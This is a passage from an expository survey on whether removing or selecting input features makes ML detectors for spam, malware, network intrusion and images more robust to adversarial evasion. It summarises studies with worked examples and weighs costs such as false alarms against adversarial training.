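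This evidence could miss successful gradient-based attacks. Such an attack could make the phishing detector confident that a page was legitimate, so the page would not be among the uncertain ones. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't rule out such attacks, and write that "maybe real attackers do compute gradients".

Outsiders can rarely inspect or query an intrusion detector, and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that continually retraining the model makes evasion even harder. elShehaby and Matrawy consider blind changes, such as random padding, the most practical option. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker who can query a detector could try random edits and keep the best one at each step, following the same strategy as a gradient-based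 attack without needing the gradient.

Tests with gradient-based attacks can be useful even though such attacks are rare. The changes that real traffic can produce within a given budget are a subset of all changes within that budget, so if a solver proves that no change within the budget fools a detector, no real flow within the budget will fool it either.

Tests on feature vectors can mislead in both directions about robustness to real attacks, although *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* holds that they inherently measure it. A high success rate may come from vectors that no real traffic could produce. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri et al. (2026) therefore treat their own unconstrained results as a weakness of the model and not as evidence that such traffic could exist. A low success rate may mislead because real attackers don't have to stay within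 the test's perturbation budget. An altered photograph has to look unchanged to a person, but as elShehaby and Matrawy note, altered traffic only has to keep working. An attacker could double the length of a flow if that helped.

This problem especially affects comparisons between feature counts. When a designer adds statistics about the server's replies, an unconstrained attack can change them, but a real attacker may not be able to. By elShehaby and Matrawy's own scores, an attacker cannot in practice change 38 of the 88 features in the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data. In their later study, attacks succeeded more often when the feature list was longer, and part of that increase may therefore come from features that no intruder could change.

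## Choosing features with attacks in mind

Ordinary feature selection keeps the features that work best on unattacked data. If two words appear in nearly the same spam messages, it usually drops one, because the second adds little accuracy. A spammer then has to disguise only one word instead of two. Several methods try to avoid this by considering attacks when choosing features.

### Selection against a simulated attacker

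Zhang and colleagues add a measure of security to the usual aim of accuracy. To keep m of the d available features, their method looks for the subset θ of size m with the highest value of

G(θ) + λS(θ)

G is the classifier's clean performance with those features, measured by accuracy in the experiments. S is how hard the classifier is to evade, measured by the average smallest change that gets a malicious input past it. λ sets the weight given to security, and λ = 0 gives an ordinary wrapper method.

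Trying every subset would take too long, so the method adds or removes one feature at a time. Forward selection starts with an empty list. In each round, it tries adding each remaining feature, trains a classifier on each resulting list, and estimates G and S on data held out from training. It keeps the feature that gives the highest total. Backward elimination starts with all the features and, in each round, drops the one whose removal leaves the highest total. Because S can grow with the length of the list, both versions divide λ by the largest S among the round's candidates.

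A made-up spam filter that can select from four words shows how this changes the choice. To keep the arithmetic simple, the filter flags any message containing a selected word. A spammer has to disguise every selected word in a message to evade the filter, so S is the average number of selected words per spam message. There are 100 spam and 100 legitimate messages, and λ is 0.5. In the first round, the largest S is 0.80, so the method multiplies each S by 0.5 ÷ 0.80 = 0.625.

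| Round 1 | Spam flagged | Legitimate mail flagged | G | S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 80 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| pharmacy | 76 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 1.35 |
| offer | 50 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| lottery | 12 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.64 |

"Pills" has the highest accuracy and the highest total, so it is the choice under both ordinary and adversarial selection. In the second round, the largest S is 1.56, and the multiplier falls to 0.32.

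| Round 2 | Spam flagged | Legitimate mail flagged | G | S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills, pharmacy | 84 | 3 | 0.905 | 1.56 | 1.41 |
| pills, offer | 90 | 21 | 0.845 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| pills, lottery | 91 | 2 | 0.945 | 0.92 | 1.24 |

Ordinary selection adds "lottery", which catches 11 spam messages that "pills" misses. Adversarial selection adds "pharmacy", which catches only four that "pills" misses but appears alongside "pills" in 72 messages. If every spammer disguises one selected word, the filter with "pharmacy" still catches those 72 messages, while the filter with "lottery" catches only one. Without an attack, the filter with "pharmacy" catches seven fewer spam messages than the filter with "lottery". With λ below about 0.1, adversarial selection would also choose "lottery" instead of "pharmacy".

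For a real classifier, the method has to simulate an attack to find the smallest successful change. The attack starts from a malicious input and follows the gradient to lower the input's score. Once the classifier labels the input legitimate, the attack moves it back towards the original to make the change smaller. This can fail if the input reaches a region where the gradient is zero, so the method runs the attack again from the nearest legitimate example and keeps the result closer to the original. For features with only a few possible values, such as the presence of a word, the attack uses the gradient to pick a few promising features, tries changing each one, and keeps the best change.

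### Results on spam and PDF malware

Zhang and colleagues tested forward selection on a public collection of about 75,000 emails. They first cut a dictionary of more than 20,000 words to the 500 that gave the most information about the label. In each of five runs, they trained linear SVMs on 2,500 emails and tested them on another 2,500. They chose λ = 0.5 to keep the loss in detection of unaltered spam to at most one percentage point. The spammer could change up to 20 words per message.

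At a false-alarm rate of 1%, ordinary and adversarial lists of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words did not differ statistically significantly in how much unaltered spam they detected. Under attack, the adversarial lists detected significantly more spam at every size, whether the spammer knew the filter completely or had to practise on a substitute trained on 500 emails. But even a spammer using the substitute could evade the filter almost every time by changing 20 words, if they knew which words the filter used.

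The PDF experiment started with 114 keyword counts and used backward elimination with a nonlinear SVM. The researchers set λ to 0.9 and kept 23, 46, 68 or 91 keywords. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords to a file but could not remove any. Adversarial selection again did better under attack in most cases, without a significant loss of accuracy on unaltered files.

These results varied much more between runs, each of which used only 500 training files. Only a few of the differences were statistically significant against an attacker with full knowledge. Against an attacker using a substitute model, adversarial selection was significantly better with 23, 46 and 68 keywords, except when the attacker added three or fewer keywords.

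In both experiments, the main comparisons were between feature lists of the same length. These comparisons show that the choice of features affects security at a given length, but they don't show that a shorter list is safer than a longer one.

### The cost of simulating attacks

Selecting 100 of 500 words by forward selection means testing 45,050 candidate lists. With the five-fold cross-validation that Zhang and colleagues used, this means training about 225,000 classifiers, not counting those needed to tune the SVM's settings. An ordinary wrapper method requires just as many, but the adversarial version also requires simulating an attack with each of the roughly 1,250 spam messages in the training set for every candidate list, or about 56 million attacks in total.

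Zhang and colleagues argue that this may not matter much because designers often select features before deployment, but it still limits how many features the method can consider. In the spam experiment, they cut the dictionary to 500 words with a filter method that ignored attacks, which may have discarded redundant words that would have made evasion harder.

Weight evenness is a poor substitute for S, although it needs only the classifier's weights and no simulated attacks. The researchers trained 200 linear classifiers and found almost no correlation between weight evenness and hardness of evasion. They suggest that evenness fails because it ignores the data. For example, a large weight on a word helps a spammer only if they can add or remove that word in their messages.

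In the PDF experiments, adversarial selection mostly kept keywords that were more common in malicious files than in legitimate ones. An attacker who can only add keywords cannot lower these counts to make a malicious file look legitimate. The results suggest another shortcut, a filter method that favours such features without training or attacking any classifier, but Zhang and colleagues left it for future work.

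Another way to save computation is to attack only the current model instead of every candidate. *Methods for Improving Robustness against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (McCarthy, 2023) describes this approach for the experiment that removed the intrusion detection features FGSM changed most. Going from 76 features to 20 this way takes 56 removals, each followed by retraining, while backward elimination would have to test 2,716 feature sets. However, this method doesn't check whether removing a different feature would have helped more.

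*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* compares feature selection with adversarial training. One selection method used attacked programs to find non-fragile features automatically, and kept less than 2% of the original set. This produced the most robust detectors in the comparison, but they were somewhat worse at telling malware from harmless programs. Adversarial training made about 95% of attacks fail without this loss.

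### Putting the attack inside training

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial LassoNet*, combine selection and adversarial training in one process. They start from LassoNet, a neural network that selects its own features. Its output is the sum of a linear part and an ordinary network:

f(x) = θ·x + N(x)

Training penalizes the size of each feature's linear weights, θⱼ, which drives some of them to exactly zero. The feature's weights into the first layer of N can be at most M times the size of θⱼ, so when θⱼ reaches zero, the feature drops out of both the linear part and N. Raising the penalty step by step produces shorter and shorter lists of features.

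The adversarial version changes only the loss. For each training example, it computes the change of L2 size ρ that raises the loss most to a first approximation:

r = ρ∇ₓL ÷ ‖∇ₓL‖₂

The method then trains on a weighted sum of the losses on clean and altered inputs, (1 − α)L(x) + αL(x + r). Features that make the loss very sensitive to small changes become less useful to the network, so the penalty is more likely to remove them. Training the full version took about 2.2 times as long as training ordinary LassoNet on one dataset, but the method doesn't require a separate attack on every candidate list of features.

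With 50 features, the adversarial version was 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate than ordinary LassoNet on each of six public datasets. In another test, on coloured digits, colour was a clue to the label in training but became unreliable in the test data. Accuracy there rose from 47.3% to 51.7%, although it varied considerably between runs. The adversarial version also selected features more consistently, as the average overlap between the lists from two runs (the number of features in both divided by the number in at least one) rose from 0.456 to 0.519.

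On a lung-cancer dataset with 1,264 measurements per sample, the adversarial version was more accurate than the ordinary one (76.4% compared with 72.1%), but it kept 256 features rather than 119. It also detected a smaller share of the cancers, 71.4% compared with 85.7%. When both versions kept about 120 features, the adversarial one did slightly worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that favouring stability too strongly can remove useful features when the list is short. The evidence is weak because the dataset had only 87 samples and the test set about 17.

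None of these experiments tested a model on inputs that an attacker had altered to fool it. They used ordinary data and data whose misleading clues had changed. The perturbation used in training can change every feature. A version designed for security could limit it to the features an attacker can change, so that training would not penalise the others.

### Many lists instead of one

Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, train several classifiers on different feature lists. They score each feature using an existing classifier. A feature's importance is the drop in accuracy when they shuffle its values across examples, divided by the total drop over all features. Its robustness is one minus its share of the total change in accuracy when they add small random noise to each feature. They call the sum of the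 two scores resilience.

Half the lists contain the features with the highest resilience, a quarter those with the highest importance, and a quarter those with the highest robustness. The lists range from a few features to all of them. The researchers train a classifier on each list with added noise and use a random third of the classifiers for each prediction.

They tested the system on 600 artificial examples with ten features. The attacker could submit inputs and see only the resulting labels.

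| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Single SVM | 94.2% | 100% |
| Full ensemble | 96.5% | 32.5% |
| Without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% |
| Without random choice of classifiers | 96.5% | 35.6% |
| Without added noise in training | 97.2% | 36.8% |

Feature selection made the largest difference of the three components. Random choice made little difference, so the ensemble should lose little robustness if an attacker overcomes the randomness by submitting each input several times and taking the most common answer. In 78% of cases, evading the full ensemble took more queries than evading the SVM.

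The resilience score can still rank a feature that the classifier ignores above an important one. A feature with 30% of the total importance and 40% of the total noise sensitivity scores 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, while an ignored feature scores 0 + 1 = 1. The lists based on importance alone partly compensate for this. The robustness score also relies on random noise, which is a poor substitute for an attack.

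Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that they used only synthetic data and did not compare their system with other robust designs. An earlier ensemble, which Zhang, Li and Ren proposed in 2024, was tested more broadly. According to Meymani and Razavi-Far, it selects features for both accuracy and robustness, trains an SVM on the features selected in each round, and uses a random group of the SVMs for each prediction. It reduced the success of white-box and black-box attacks on spam, malware and handwritten-digit classifiers.

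### Dropping directions instead of features

Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the input's dimensionality by combining features instead of selecting them. It first finds the direction in which the training data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The classifier uses only an input's positions along the first k directions.

*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) proposed PCA as a defence because directions with little variance can be especially useful to an attacker. A linear classifier has to give such a direction a large weight to get information from it. If one direction has a standard deviation of 10 and another 0.1, the second needs 100 times the weight of the first to have the same influence on the classifier's output for ordinary inputs.

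If each direction contributes 1 to a malicious input's score, the margin is 2, and an L2 change of 0.2 is enough to reach the threshold. Almost all of that change is along the second direction. Removing that direction halves the margin to 1 but raises the smallest successful change to 10, which is 50 times as large.

A neural network or linear SVM could in principle learn to ignore low-variance directions, but ordinary training does little to encourage this because those directions help classify clean data. Consistent with this, Bhagoji and colleagues found that an SVM trained on handwritten digits gave large weights to many directions with very little variance.

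The table shows the effect of PCA on attackers who knew about the defence. The attack on the neural network is Carlini and Wagner's.

| Data and classifier | Directions kept | Clean accuracy | L2 budget | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, linear SVM | 80 of 784 | 91.5% to 90.6% | 0.5 | 99.0% to 19.8% |
| Digits, neural network | 40 of 784 | 97.5% to 96.7% | 1.0 | about 65% to 29.5% |
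| Phone motion sensors, linear SVM | 70 of 561 | 96.7% to 94.4% | 0.5 | 77.3% to 48.3% |

The attacker changes the original pixels or sensor features whether or not the classifier uses PCA. An L2 budget is therefore directly comparable between the two models, and the dispute over absolute and normalised distance doesn't arise.

Bhagoji and colleagues also tried a variant called anti-whitening, which shrinks low-variance directions instead of removing them. The classifier can still use those directions, but only with larger weights, which training discourages. On the digit network, one setting gave a clean accuracy of 97.3%, compared with 96.7% for PCA with 40 directions. A simpler gradient attack with an L2 budget of 1.5 succeeded 34.4% of the time against this setting, compared with 39.2% against PCA and 72.4% without a defence.

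The benefit depends on the type of network. Bhagoji and colleagues found only a marginal improvement for a convolutional network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) repeated the digit experiment and found that keeping 25 directions made a fully connected network nearly three times as robust, but still easier to fool than almost any unprotected convolutional network. The study also found that training a convolutional network on digits projected onto the main directions and then turned back into images did not improve robustness.

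PCA also doesn't account for which features an attacker can change. Suppose two features of a network flow both record its total bytes. They are always equal, so their sum varies a lot and their difference is always zero. An attack that edits the feature vector directly can make them differ, and PCA protects the detector by dropping the difference. But no real flow could make them differ. A real attacker who pads packets raises both features together, and PCA is likely to keep that direction. PCA could therefore lower the measured attack success rate without stopping this attacker, whereas selection by perturb-ability would remove both features.

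### Four standard methods and five classifiers

Meymani and Razavi-Far compared PCA with three standard selection methods. Permutation importance ranks features by how much a model's performance falls when their values are shuffled. Recursive elimination repeatedly trains a model and removes the features it relies on least. Univariate mutual information scores each feature separately.

They used a malware dataset with 16 classes, more than 11,000 samples and more than 260 features, and tested three kinds of attack:

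- Label flipping changes the labels of 5% or 15% of the training examples, chosen near an SVM's decision boundary.
- A backdoor attack adds 0.01 to every second feature in 20% of the training examples and gives them a label of the attacker's choice. The attacker then makes the same small change to the test inputs.
- A universal perturbation adds one number to every feature of every test input. The attacker tries 1,000 values between −ε and ε and uses the one that raises the classifiers' average loss most.

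The first two attacks corrupt the training data, so only the third resembles the evasion attacks studied in most work on input dimension. The table shows whether each reduction method decreased or increased the accuracy lost to universal perturbations at budgets of 0.25 and 0.5.

| Classifier | Permutation importance | Mutual information | PCA | Recursive elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | smaller | smaller | smaller | smaller |
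| Decision tree | smaller | smaller | smaller | larger |
| Random forest | smaller only at 0.5 | smaller only at 0.5 | larger | larger in most tests of all attacks |
| Neural network | smaller | smaller | smaller | smaller |
| Nearest neighbours | smaller only at 0.5 | smaller | larger | larger at 0.25 |

Permutation importance and mutual information helped most consistently across the study. PCA and recursive elimination looked worse by macro-F1, which counts all 16 classes equally, than by accuracy. By macro-F1, both methods increased the damage from universal perturbations in most cases, which suggests that the smaller classes had losses that didn't show up in the accuracy scores.

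The effects against label flipping and backdoors were mostly small for the decision tree and nearest neighbours. *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022) reports a clearer benefit from PCA against a different attack on the training data. Reducing the number of dimensions made that attack less effective on both digits and motion-sensor data, but it reduced ordinary performance more on the sensor data than on the digits.

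The universal perturbation is a weak test of robustness to gradient-based attacks. Adding c to every feature shifts a linear score by c times the sum of the weights, so positive and negative weights cancel. FGSM avoids this cancellation, and with 260 weights of equal size and random signs, it would typically shift the score about 16 times as far. A reduction method that helps against the universal perturbation may therefore do little against FGSM. Meymani and Razavi-Far leave other evasion attacks to future work.

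They summarise each result with a mitigation score:

(clean before − attacked before) − (clean after − attacked after)

"Before" and "after" refer to feature reduction, and each term is either accuracy or macro-F1. A positive score means the attack causes a smaller drop after the reduction than before it. The researchers note that the score measures relative robustness, not absolute performance.

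Suppose an attack lowers a detector's accuracy from 95% to 75%. After feature reduction, its clean accuracy is only 70%, and the attack lowers that to 65%. The drop has shrunk from 20 points to 5, which gives a mitigation score of +15, even though the detector is now less accurate both with and without the attack. This happens because the score equals the gain in accuracy under attack (here −10) plus the loss in clean accuracy (here 25). For the same accuracy under attack, a reduction method therefore scores higher if it lowers clean accuracy more.

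## What removing features costs in ordinary detection

When Bao and colleagues cut a detector to ten features, its accuracy fell by between 0.3 and about 6 percentage points, and elShehaby and Matrawy's intrusion detectors had F1-scores of at least 0.96 with only 12 features. Though losses of this size seem small, they apply nearly all the time, while the added robustness helps only occasionally, because most traffic is harmless and few intruders are known to compute their changes carefully.

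### Ten thousand weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which weak features help a classifier greatly unless an attack makes them misleading. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d other features is normally distributed, with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

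Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class moves that mean from 0.03 to −0.03 and reduces accuracy to 0.13%, but a shift of that size can't change the sign of the first feature.

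| Shift in each feature | Accuracy of the average | Accuracy of the first feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% |

Deleting the weak features lowers clean accuracy by almost five points, and it helps only if the attacker can shift each feature by more than about 0.014. Even against a shift of 0.06, the average makes fewer mistakes overall if less than about 5% of inputs are attacks of this kind. That share may rise once attackers learn that these attacks work.

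A cleverer classifier can't escape the conflict by combining both kinds of feature. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under an L∞ attack with ε ≥ 2η is at most

δ × p ÷ (1 − p)

where p is how often the first feature matches the label. With p = 0.95, this is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

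The number 19 comes from the inputs on which the first feature and the weak features indicate different classes. On clean data, the first feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, while the weak features almost always indicate the right class. To reach 99% accuracy, a classifier has to follow the weak features in at least four fifths of these conflicts. The attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class, so they now conflict with the first feature on the 95% of inputs where the first feature is right. The classifier still follows the first feature in at most a fifth of conflicts, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. More training data would not help, because the bound holds even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the data distribution.

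Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers trained to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. They then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. With few pixels, the resulting classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one, and adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. This is one of the clearest results in favour of removing features, although it concerns a linear model and an easy task.

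### Predictive but fragile patterns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image networks are vulnerable because they rely on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can reverse with a small change. A feature in this sense may combine thousands of pixels and is not a single measured input.

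To show that such patterns carry real information, they used PGD to alter each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until an ordinary network gave it a randomly chosen label, then stored the altered image with that label. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. In a second version, they gave all images of one class the same wrong label, so any visible pattern the network learned would mislead it on the test. The network trained on this version still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly.

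They also tried removing the fragile patterns. Starting from unrelated images, they adjusted the pixels until an adversarially trained network represented each one much as it represented a given training image. Ordinary training on the new images gave the results in the middle row.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, L2 attack of 0.25 | Accuracy, L2 attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
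| Ordinary, fragile patterns removed | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Removal made the network much more robust, but adversarial training on the original images did better in every column.

Later researchers have mostly agreed that fragile patterns can be useful, but have disputed how much this explains. Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that faint traces of robust patterns could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in one random-label experiment. This objection is weaker for the version with fixed wrong labels, where such traces would lower accuracy. Nakkiran (2019) constructed successful attacks in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that exploit quirks of one classifier rather than any property of the data.

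*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the patterns remain useful when a network learns without labels. In contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image, images containing only robust patterns gave 79% of the accuracy of the original CIFAR-10 images, while those containing only fragile patterns gave 43%. Li and colleagues concluded that fragile patterns are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on *superposition*, the storage of more concepts than a network has units.

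In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues and found both mechanisms. For each successful attack on a network, they checked whether the change also affected four other networks trained in the same way. If it didn't, they counted the attack as exploiting a bug in the first network. Many of the weakest attacks exploited bugs, while stronger ones mostly exploited fragile patterns. Adversarial training gave some protection against both.

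Crawford and colleagues also found that supposedly robust images still contain fragile patterns. Under an L∞ attack of 8/255, a network trained normally on such images was 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Removing fragile inputs from a detector may similarly leave some behind, and it doesn't directly fix bugs in how the model uses the remaining inputs.

### Whether the trade-off is inherent

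The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' task overlap heavily between the classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real image classes don't overlap this way. They measured the L∞ distance between each training image and the nearest one from another class. After they excluded a few duplicate or very noisy images, the smallest distance was about seven times the usual attack budget for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, three times for house numbers and 36 times for a subset of ImageNet.

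If the gap between classes is more than twice the attacker's budget, an accurate and robust classifier exists, as in Pal and colleagues' argument about separate regions. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in image classification comes from current training methods, although they measured only particular samples.

Their experiments suggest that poor generalisation causes part of the loss. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images, while an ordinary network got 93.8% of test images right. On images of house numbers, adding dropout to one robust training method raised its clean accuracy from 92.4% to 95.2% and its accuracy under PGD attack from 51.4% to 55.2%. Dropout therefore closed most of the gap in clean accuracy with an ordinary network that also used dropout, which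 scored 96.7%.

Security data may not be as well separated, since an attacker can make malware imitate harmless software. Removing a feature cannot increase the separation, because the distance between any two inputs stays the same or shrinks in all four norms. If a malicious flow and a benign one differ only in that feature, they become identical, and no training method can produce a classifier that tells them apart. The argument from separated classes is therefore a reason to keep features and train the model to use them robustly.

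*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the decision boundary that makes the fewest errors on clean data with the one that makes the fewest under attack, allowing boundaries of any shape. Under certain conditions on the data, which don't require a gap between the classes, the distance between the two boundaries is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the clean boundary is smooth enough.

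They contrast this with Tsipras and colleagues' result, which they describe as applying to linear classifiers, although its bound covers every classifier. The two results are compatible. The constant in the smooth case typically grows in proportion to the number of features, so with 10,000 features even a small ε may allow a large shift. The proof also assumes continuous probability densities, which rules out a feature that takes only the values +1 and −1. For a classifier trained on a finite sample, the guarantee needs on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, where d is the number of features and C is between 1.5 and 3. With 12 features and ε = 0.1, that is at least 10¹⁸ examples, ignoring a constant factor.

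### False alarms on an ordinary day

Suppose a network carries a million flows a day, of which 999,000 are benign and 1,000 malicious. If removing features raises a detector's false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, analysts get 999 more false alarms every day. At five minutes each, checking them takes about 83 hours, or about ten eight-hour working days.

| | False-alarm rate 0.1% | False-alarm rate 0.2% |
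|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 999 | 1,998 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 49% | 32% |
| F1-score on this traffic | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| F1-score on a test set that is 20% malicious | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The last row shows how a test set with many attacks can hide the problem. The change that doubles the number of false alarms lowers the F1-score there by only 0.002 and accuracy by less than 0.1 points. So a difference that seems negligible when comparing feature lists may be the most important one in practice.

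The designer could raise the alarm threshold to bring the false-alarm rate back to 0.1%, but the detector would then miss more malicious flows.

### Blind spots

Average performance can also stay high when a detector misses every instance of one kind of attack. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is true of every flow in a rare attack and of no other flow. If the attack makes up one in 1,000 malicious flows, deleting the feature lowers recall by at most 0.1 percentage points, yet the detector may now miss that attack every time. Scoring each kind of attack separately would reveal this only if the test data included that attack. No selection method based on labelled data can recognise which feature will matter for an attack that doesn't exist yet.

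Adversarial inputs can also reduce detection of one kind of network attack far more than another. Raj and colleagues found that they lowered the F1-score for reconnaissance, in which an intruder probes a network for weak points, by up to 78%. The score for another category fell by only 0.04%.

An attacker can freely change any feature that a detector no longer measures. If a detector ignores packet sizes, padding can't fool it, but an intruder can send out stolen data in packets of any size without affecting the score. Some features are valuable because tampering changes them. The 40 hand-chosen features in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* include signs that someone has removed a program's digital signature or modified the small legacy program at the start of a Windows file. A selection method that used only untampered files might discard both.

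The same study tests reduced lists on unfamiliar malware. Its training data contained 120 malware families, and its test data contained 550 others. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen malicious program scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

| Model | All EMBER features | 40 hand-chosen features | Automatic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
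| Random forest | 96.2% | 94.6% | 95.2% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 97.5% | 92.3% | 93.8% |

Automatic selection kept only features whose values none of the sample attacks had lowered. For the gradient-boosted trees, it raised the number of wrongly ordered pairs from 25 to 62 in 1,000. Detectors using the shorter lists could still detect new families in general, but an average over 550 families could hide some that they missed entirely. The AUC also covers every possible threshold, while a detector in practical use needs a very low false-alarm rate. The families came from a single collection, so the test doesn't show how well detectors using these lists would detect malware from later years.

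Relying on fewer patterns can help when conditions change, if the discarded patterns are fragile. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on five sets of medical images, then tested both on images altered by noise, blur, compression and similar effects not designed to fool a network. Accuracies are averaged over the classes.

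| Images | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial training | Corrupted, ordinary | Corrupted, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Across the five sets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points and raised accuracy on corrupted images in four of them. Mouton and colleagues note that their corruptions were artificial and that images from another hospital might give different results. *Natural Jammers* (2026) found that fragile patterns can mislead ordinary networks even on some unmodified images, and that robust networks handle those images better.

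The results support relying less on fragile patterns, but these networks still received every pixel, so the results don't show that deleting inputs would have the same benefit. According to *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), the effect of adversarial training on performance with changed data depends strongly on how separable the features are.

### Removal compared with adversarial training

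Adversarial training works partly by removing features, as the digit classifier's zero weights showed. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained models systematically drop fragile features, and suggests that keeping them raises the loss on attacked inputs. Unlike removing features outright, adversarial training adjusts each feature's influence while fitting the rest of the model, and can reduce that influence without eliminating it.

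In the malware study, adversarial training with all the EMBER features gave both the random forest and the gradient-boosted trees an AUC of 97.6%, compared with 95.2% and 93.8% after automatic feature selection. Both models did at least as well as they had without any defence. Feature selection still stopped slightly more of the attacks.

Adversarial training with PGD on full-size photographs also gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness than shrinking the photographs did. The digit classifier that used a few well-chosen pixels is an exception.

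Removing features usually reduces computation. elShehaby and Matrawy found that training took longer with more features and more layers, and a system that no longer computes a feature does less work on every flow. Adversarial training adds computation when the model is trained but not when it is used. Ilyas and colleagues used seven PGD steps per training example, each needing its own gradient, so training took roughly eight times as much computation as usual. Choosing the features can also take a lot of computation if the method has to simulate attacks on thousands of candidate lists.

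Feature selection and adversarial training both depend on the attack that the designer expects. In the malware study, both learned from the same 1,033 attacked programs, and the test used eight attacks from a single toolkit. An attacker with a new way of editing programs might defeat either. In *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* (2025), an adversarially trained detector's accuracy fell only from 95.3% on clean traffic to 94.5% under FGSM, but FGSM is a one-step attack, so this is weak evidence that the detector would withstand stronger ones.

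Preparing for too large an attack also lowers accuracy on clean images. The table gives Tsipras and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 networks trained and attacked with the same L∞ budget. An ordinary network classified 92.2% of clean images correctly.

| Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

A designer who trained a model to resist perturbations of 8/255 when attackers could manage only 2/255 would give up ten points of clean accuracy unnecessarily. Deleting features that attackers can't change is the equivalent mistake in feature selection. The designer can easily correct either mistake by retraining the model if the system still records all the measurements. If the system has stopped collecting a feature, that feature's past values may be lost.

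*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* also tests a compromise that combines fragile features instead of deleting them. For example, if an attacker replaces calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to CreateFileEx, the first count falls and the second rises, but their sum stays the same. The method, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of attacks and feeds them to a network whose malware score never falls when an input rises. Compared with an ordinary neural network on the same features, it raised the AUC from 91.6% to 93.0% and the share of malware still detected under every attack from 82% to 96%. Its robustness guarantee holds only if the training examples cover every kind of edit the attacker can make.
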